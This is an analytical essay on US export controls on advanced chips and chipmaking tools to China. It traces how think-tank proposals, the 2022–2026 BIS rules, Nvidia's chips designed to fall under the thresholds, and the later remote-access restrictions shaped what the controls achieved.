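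In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the magazine The Wire China that this hurt Huawei far less than officials had expected. Suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC complied. Khan took this as proof that option 6B worked, since no advanced fab could operate without American equipment. He still advised using it sparingly because it imposed American law on allies.

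In 2022 BIS applied the idea to a whole country. A chip made in Taiwan came under US rules if three conditions held:

1. It was the direct product of certain US software or technology, or came from a plant whose major equipment was.
2. It exceeded the performance threshold for AI chips.
3. The seller knew it was going to China or into a product bound for China.

A Chinese company that designed its own AI chip could therefore no longer have TSMC make the chip and send it back. In some cases the company also needed a US licence to send its own design technology out of China for manufacture. BIS wrote similar rules for supercomputers and for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

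The table compares Khan's options with the rule.

| Khan's option | Provision in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1A: lithography | No new entry for lithography machines; left to talks with the Netherlands and Japan |
| 1B: other chipmaking tools | Licences for eleven kinds of deposition tool, and for all US-controlled goods going to fabs past the thresholds |
| 2 and 3: materials, and EDA for fabs | No separate lists, but the same fab thresholds apply |
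| 4 and 5: EDA, design IP and design kits | No general control on Chinese chip designers |
| 6A: chips | Licences for AI chips and computers containing them |
| 6B: chips made abroad with US tools or software | Foreign direct product rules for AI chips, supercomputers and 28 organisations |
| 6C: chips made abroad with US design IP | None |
| 7: design IP sent to China | Licences for technology to develop or produce the controlled AI chips |
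| 8: cloud computing | None |

BIS also followed Khan's advice on licensing. It would presume denial for most applications but decide case by case on those for plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries.

### Why commercial buyers lost access

Khan's advice on chip sales depended on being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Allen argued in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, written soon after the rule came out, that officials no longer believed they could. In 2015 the Obama administration had barred Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university obtained the banned chips through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. Allen reasoned that if military-civil fusion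 meant any commercial sale might supply the army, the only workable way to prevent military use was to ban all sales.

Officials had another reason, which would apply even if they could screen buyers perfectly. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reports that they saw the American lead in AI as critical to national security in its own right. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Three weeks before the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, an aim that even sales to ordinary Chinese AI companies would work against.

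Khan had also warned that broad controls on chips could do severe and lasting damage to the American industry. When news of the AI chip limits emerged in September 2022, ahead of the full rule, critics objected that Nvidia's lost revenue would help Chinese designers catch up. Allen thought they would have been right if BIS had imposed only the chip limits. But the full rule also covered tools and foreign foundries, so a Chinese designer could win Nvidia's customers and still struggle to get advanced chips made. This argument depends on the tool controls working. The chip limits were at least narrower than the broad controls Khan had feared, since they affected a fairly small part of the market.

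### Why the United States acted first

BIS called the new controls unilateral and promised to replace them if an international regime adopted its own controls. Khan had written that all the producing countries should apply a control together or not at all, since Chinese customers would otherwise buy from a competitor. He was not entirely consistent, though, because he called unilateral use of the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful approach for AI chips.

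Estevez partly answered the worry about competitors when he told CNAS that only American firms made the eleven or so listed tools, and that he expected a deal with the allies before ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop their own. This fits Khan's advice, but the fab thresholds fit it less well because they also stopped American vendors from selling advanced Chinese fabs more common etching and inspection tools, some of which foreign firms also sold.

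Estevez described going first as a down payment that showed the allies the United States had "skin in the game". Khan had used the same phrase and the same bargaining logic in 2021, when he argued for controlling American tools alongside lithography. The phrase is common, and Estevez said the allies had been asking for such a commitment, so his use of it is poor evidence that he took it from Khan.

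Several factors also affected when the controls were issued. According to The Wire China, Biden had approved them by early 2022, but talks with the Netherlands and Japan were slow. Meanwhile, CSIS reported that Chinese firms were buying far more equipment than they needed for current production. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and naval exercises around the island. A former official said the exercises made steps already under way more urgent. Estevez, however, said they issued the rule simply because it was ready.

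The talks sped up afterwards. In January 2023 Sullivan met separately in Washington with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the American lead. Khan's first option required their cooperation. The three countries still disagreed over which companies and tools to cover and whether their nationals could service machines in China, and the American rules were stricter on each point. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that they were losing ground to foreign rivals, much as Khan had predicted. Imposing its own controls first probably helped Washington get a deal, but the talks had already gone on for months and might have succeeded anyway.

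### How much came from CSET?

By 2021 Khan, Matheny, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, another CSET scholar, had joined the Biden administration. So had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. The Wire China reports that they and other CSET alumni worked across the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. As early as the presidential transition, they had been told to work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and they later extended the plan to AI chips and to foreign manufacturers.

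Some of the people who had proposed the ideas went on to develop the policy, which is better evidence of influence than any resemblance between the brief and the rule. Allen called CSET and the Commission the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. Matheny belonged to both institutions.

Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia based their study of Biden's China strategy (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) on interviews with 33 former officials. They caution that their interviewees may have inflated their own roles. Chivvis and Hsia conclude that the administration built on earlier efforts and made them more systematic.

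Before Khan's 2021 brief came out, the first Trump administration had already extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had found a chokepoint and the Trump administration had shown that the legal tools to exploit it existed. The Commission also argued for export controls in a 750-page report to Congress in 2021.

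The plan also needed political backing and someone to push it through. Biden asked for narrow, surgical controls, but told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China. Sullivan supported the plan early. At a Christmas party in 2021, he asked why they would do this to China but not to Russia. Two months later, the United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia. Several former officials named Chhabra as a key architect because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said the team stretched existing law as far as it could go.

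CSET's research probably mattered most in the choice of targets. Without it, a new administration might well have kept adding individual companies to the Entity List, as Trump's had. Someone had to study the supply chain before the government could write controls on a whole country's fabs, with separate limits for logic and memory. That person could have come from outside CSET, since the Commission's staff were reaching similar conclusions and BIS had its own technical staff.

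### The argument over philanthropic influence

Two articles in the American socialist magazine Jacobin argue that a philanthropic network steered US foreign policy. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) uses public documents to argue that longtermists were key players in Biden's decision. Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and many of them fear a catastrophe from advanced AI. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) goes further, claiming there was every sign that CSET had carefully directed the controls. It stresses CSET's funding from Open Philanthropy and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good.

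Much of the factual basis is sound. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's launch, CSET scholars publicly called for chip controls, and several then took government jobs where they could design such controls. A donor can affect policy this way without instructing anyone, by deciding which experts will be available when a new administration starts hiring. That influence deserves public scrutiny, even from people who like the controls.

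The claim that CSET directed the controls is much weaker. In CSET's most detailed proposal, Khan advised keeping commercial chip sales open and acting with allies, and the Biden administration did neither. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Khan and his colleagues could have changed their minds in office. But the policy also needed the president's approval and the cooperation of several departments, and the Trump administration had begun using export controls against Huawei before Khan published his first brief on chips.

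It is also hard to show that longtermist motives prevailed. Khan warned in 2021 that a race between AI developers could compromise safety, which is close to the fear Jacobin describes. But the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing nuclear weapons, missiles, military decision-making and surveillance. An official could support the controls on those grounds without any view about the distant future. In a forum discussion of *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one reader made a similar point about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the Commission, arguing that speaking about existential risk from AI, as many people have, does not make someone a longtermist. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans asked for stricter ones, which is difficult to attribute to one foundation's grants.

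## When has technical knowledge decided whether later controls worked?

Under the October 2022 rule, two numbers on a chip's datasheet determined whether an exporter needed a licence to send it to China. Nvidia's response to them is the clearest case of a technical detail deciding what a control achieved.

### How Nvidia got under the 2022 threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS required a licence only if the score was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) with other chips, not counting memory. Multiplying by the number of bits makes different formats comparable, since a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision gets the same score in both formats.

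NVIDIA (2021) lists the A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, at 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it lists 624 trillion, which also gives 4,992. The datasheet has a second 16-bit figure, 624 trillion, for models with many zero weights that the chip can skip. That figure would give 9,984, but BIS counts only the speed without this shortcut. The A100's NVLink connections to other GPUs run at 600 GB/s, so the chip met both conditions.

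Nvidia then released the A800 for China. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, it differed from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, which was 400 GB/s. With the 64 GB/s of its ordinary PCIe connection, the total was still only 464 GB/s. The A800 therefore had the same score of 4,992 and needed no licence. Nvidia made a similar change to the newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

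Slower links matter because GPUs that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. An exchange takes one and a half times as long at 400 GB/s as at 600. If A100s spent a tenth of their time waiting for these exchanges, the same training run on A800s would take about 5% longer. A buyer who could not get A100s would lose little by using A800s instead.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The rule also had a simpler logical flaw. If a chip needs a licence only when it meets two conditions, its designer can avoid the licence by failing whichever one requires the smaller sacrifice. Anyone can spot that flaw, but it takes some knowledge of chips to see how little designers would sacrifice by slowing the links.

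### The 2023 formula and the H20

BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it had learned of further chips that were nearly as good for training AI as the controlled ones. Data-centre chips now fell under the strictest controls if they had either:

- a score of 4,800 or more, or
- a score of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92.

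Performance density is the score divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. BIS added it so that buyers could not get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. If a designer splits an 800 mm² chip with a score of 6,000 into three equal parts, each part scores 2,000 but has the same density as the original, 7.5, so it still needs a licence.

The A800 failed the first test immediately, and Lenovo withdrew it that month. CSIS wrongly describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. The lower number applies only to dense chips, so a researcher who relied on that summary would misjudge which chips Nvidia could still sell.

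BIS also created a lower tier, for which an exporter had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a licence. This tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, at 148 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. That gives a score of 2,368, which is 32 points below the first limit. The second limit would have applied only if the die had been smaller than 740 mm², and Nvidia's Hopper dies measure about 814 mm².

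| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | No licence (slow links) | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | No licence (low score) | No licence (low score) |

The H20 has less than half the A100's computing speed but twice its memory bandwidth, which neither formula included. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new word or part of a word. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the A100 can read them about 29 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 would produce text about twice as fast, despite its lower score. When a data centre serves many users at once, each reading of the weights produces text for many of them, so the A100's computing speed matters more.

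BIS had technical advice from its industry advisory committees, which it consulted before the 2022 rule and worked with extensively on the revision. Part of the difficulty was that officials disagreed over how strict to be. The Wire China reports that they argued about the threshold for months, and that the other agencies and the White House rejected a Commerce Department proposal to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, said officials had done their best with information that kept changing.

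### Memory, machines and foundries

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to memory, which the formulas had left out. According to CSIS, the new controls stopped sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the HBM2E generation onwards. Chinese firms had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors used Samsung's. SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers, had 53% of the market in 2023. Huawei now needed a source of memory to go with its processor dies, however many of them it could get.

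This is probably the best example of supply-chain knowledge producing a good target. But it came more than two years after the first controls, and Chinese firms could keep the memory they had already bought. It also left Nvidia free to sell the H20, which carries 96 gigabytes of the newer HBM3, until the Trump administration restricted that chip in the spring of 2025.

The December package also covered chipmaking equipment. Until then, American toolmakers could supply advanced Chinese fabs from their factories abroad, as long as no US persons took part. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to these machines, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. It also added to the control list tools used on both old and new production lines, especially those that help a fab print fine patterns in several passes with older DUV machines.

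One loophole came from the layout of a SMIC site, where a bridge joined an advanced fab to an older one and an overhead track carried wafers between them. A supplier could lawfully sell a machine to the older fab, and SMIC could then use it on advanced wafers. BIS responded by warning exporters about buildings physically connected to an advanced fab. Finding this loophole required knowledge of the specific site, because no general account of chipmaking would have revealed the bridge.

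The chips that TSMC made for Huawei exposed a different weakness, the company's lack of reliable knowledge about who was behind an order. News broke in October 2024 that TSMC might have made them without knowing who the customer was. Technical ignorance can't explain the mistake, because TSMC's engineers understand chips better than any export official. BIS had given foundries a list of warning signs a year earlier. In January 2025 it went further with a new rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) later corrected. The rule required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip, unless its designer was on an approved or authorised list or the foundry could show otherwise.

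### The prediction of 2020

Khan and Flynn predicted in April 2020 that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands denied it their equipment. They estimated that China's share of world chip capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when weighted by chip quality. They also predicted, more narrowly, that without EUV lithography Chinese fabs would not get beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future.

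In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SMIC had made the chip with DUV machines and several passes per layer, as TSMC had done for its own early 7 nm chips. Many people took the phone as proof that the controls had failed, but Khan and Flynn's narrower prediction had allowed for 7 nm production by this method. The phone does show that the 16/14 nm line in the 2022 rule was a legal limit rather than a physical one, since a fab could go below it with machines it already owned.

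The broader prediction is harder to test because the three countries never imposed the controls it was based on. Khan and Flynn wanted them to withhold lithography machines capable of 45 nm and below, along with other key tools. The governments chose much narrower limits. The Dutch did not agree to restrict the best DUV machines until March 2023, American firms could supply advanced fabs from abroad until December 2024, and older fabs kept buying equipment. A person familiar with the American toolmakers' lobbying told The Wire China that "smart, targeted regulations" had let them keep doing a lot of business in China, and that this may have been a mistake. SMIC's progress is therefore little evidence of what a full embargo would have done.

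Making AI chips in large numbers is also much harder than making a 7 nm chip for a phone. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. Soon afterwards David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. So two senior officials in the same administration disagreed about the fact the 2020 argument depends on. Even if Lutnick's number was right, China still had foreign machines at the time, so the number doesn't show how long its fabs could run without new ones.

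### Bargaining over the H20 and H200

By 2025 the H20's strengths were well known, but that knowledge did not settle whether Nvidia could sell it to China. The Trump administration banned its sale to China, then reversed itself in August in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Trump called the chip "obsolete", a word that two analysts traced to Nvidia's private talking points. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made his case directly to the president. An administration official pointed out that the H20 now at least needed a licence, which the Biden administration had never required.

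EDA software went through the same cycle faster. In May 2025 the United States restricted it in retaliation for China's limits on rare earths, then lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to resume some rare earth sales. Matt Axelrod, who ran enforcement at BIS under Biden, said the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage. CSET had identified EDA as a chokepoint years earlier, and its chokepoint status made it useful in a trade negotiation, regardless of its value as a security control.

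Trump also said he might allow a version of Nvidia's B300 with 30 to 50% of its performance removed. Lennart Heim of RAND calculated that even with half its performance removed, the chip would outperform the H100 and far exceed the 2023 thresholds. Khan objected that Chinese companies could make up for a weaker chip by buying more, so unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

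In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold. To qualify, a chip had to score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. BIS had begun to count memory bandwidth, the gap the H20 had exposed, but in a rule that let stronger chips through. Better measurement improved the drafting of the rule but did not affect the decision about how much to sell.

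### Smuggling and rented computing

A threshold only affects chips whose sellers obey it. CSIS cites investigations that found smuggled orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. Huang has said there is no evidence that anyone diverts AI chips. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation published a report on smuggling in March 2025, and said that Nvidia asked him for a meeting within an hour of its release and made the same claim. He thought only a totally uninformed person could believe it. Finding smuggled servers is mainly a job for investigators, who need shipping records and informants more than knowledge of lithography.

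Chinese companies could also use American chips lawfully without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Khan had listed large cloud purchases among his options in 2021. In October 2023 BIS restricted chip sales to the foreign data centres of Chinese-owned companies and asked cloud providers for comments on further rules. Chinese customers could still rent from other providers.

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is a combined score of 12,000,000, about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s, in a single data centre or several linked ones. The rule also applies when an operator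 takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The combined score comes from the 2023 formula, so chip knowledge helped here too, but the harder questions are about law and cloud services. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. A Chinese company might also stay below the limit at each of several unlinked data centres. This would make it awkward to train one large model, which needs fast connections, but would still be practical for answering users' questions. The rule took effect on November 19, too recently for anyone to know how well it works. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary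 measures'* (2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in response.

### The loss of specialist staff

In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the unusual admission that the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) wrote the rule. BIS staff had also not helped draft the EDA controls of May 2025.

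Both BIS and the NSC had lost many of their specialists by then. In April 2025 Trump dismissed David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed the directorate, which had done much of the work on Biden's controls. In July the State Department shut its office for emerging technology. In September The Wire China reported that BIS had lost at least 30% of its export control policy and licensing staff through cuts and resignations.

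One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Others said that tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck and that work on a long-term strategy for AI chips had slowed. Several blamed the departures for the delay in turning Trump's AI plan into rules. The State Department replied that its reorganisation had sped up decisions without harming core capabilities.

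Most of these critics were former officials, and some had helped build the system they were defending. The backlog also held up sales to China, so it is hard to say whether it tightened or loosened the controls overall. A fully staffed NSC might not have changed Trump's mind about the H20. Understaffing most directly weakens rules that depend on details, because a president can decide to restrict a kind of chip, but someone still has to write a definition that Nvidia can't design around within months.

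### Did the controls slow China?

Supporters of the controls point to China's chip shortage. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the NSC under Trump and Biden, called advanced chips China's biggest constraint in the AI race and described the H20 sales as a bridge to self-reliance. Lutnick's estimate of Chinese output and Huawei's dependence on Korean memory support her view. On this view, the loopholes are a reason to tighten the rules.

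Nvidia says the controls enriched Huawei and cost American taxpayers billions without a single benefit. The company has an interest in saying so, but Gina Raimondo, who extended the controls as Biden's Commerce Secretary, also said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". A Chinese firm that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier, which can spend the money on developing better chips. Khan and Flynn accepted this reasoning in 2020, which is why they favoured commercial chip sales to China.

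Sales figures don't establish whether the controls worked. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, which shows how much it could still sell there with the A800, H800 and H20. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same period. That fall is consistent with controls holding back sales to China, but it would also have happened if demand had grown faster elsewhere.

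China's drive for self-reliance also predates the controls. Khan and Flynn reported in 2020 that Beijing planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years and wanted to be independent by 2030. The controls can't have caused that plan, but they gave Chinese chip buyers a stronger reason to support it. They can leave Chinese developers short of chips now and also make Chinese chipmakers stronger later. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether Huawei and SMIC can turn the extra demand into production, which in turn depends on how well the equipment and memory controls hold.
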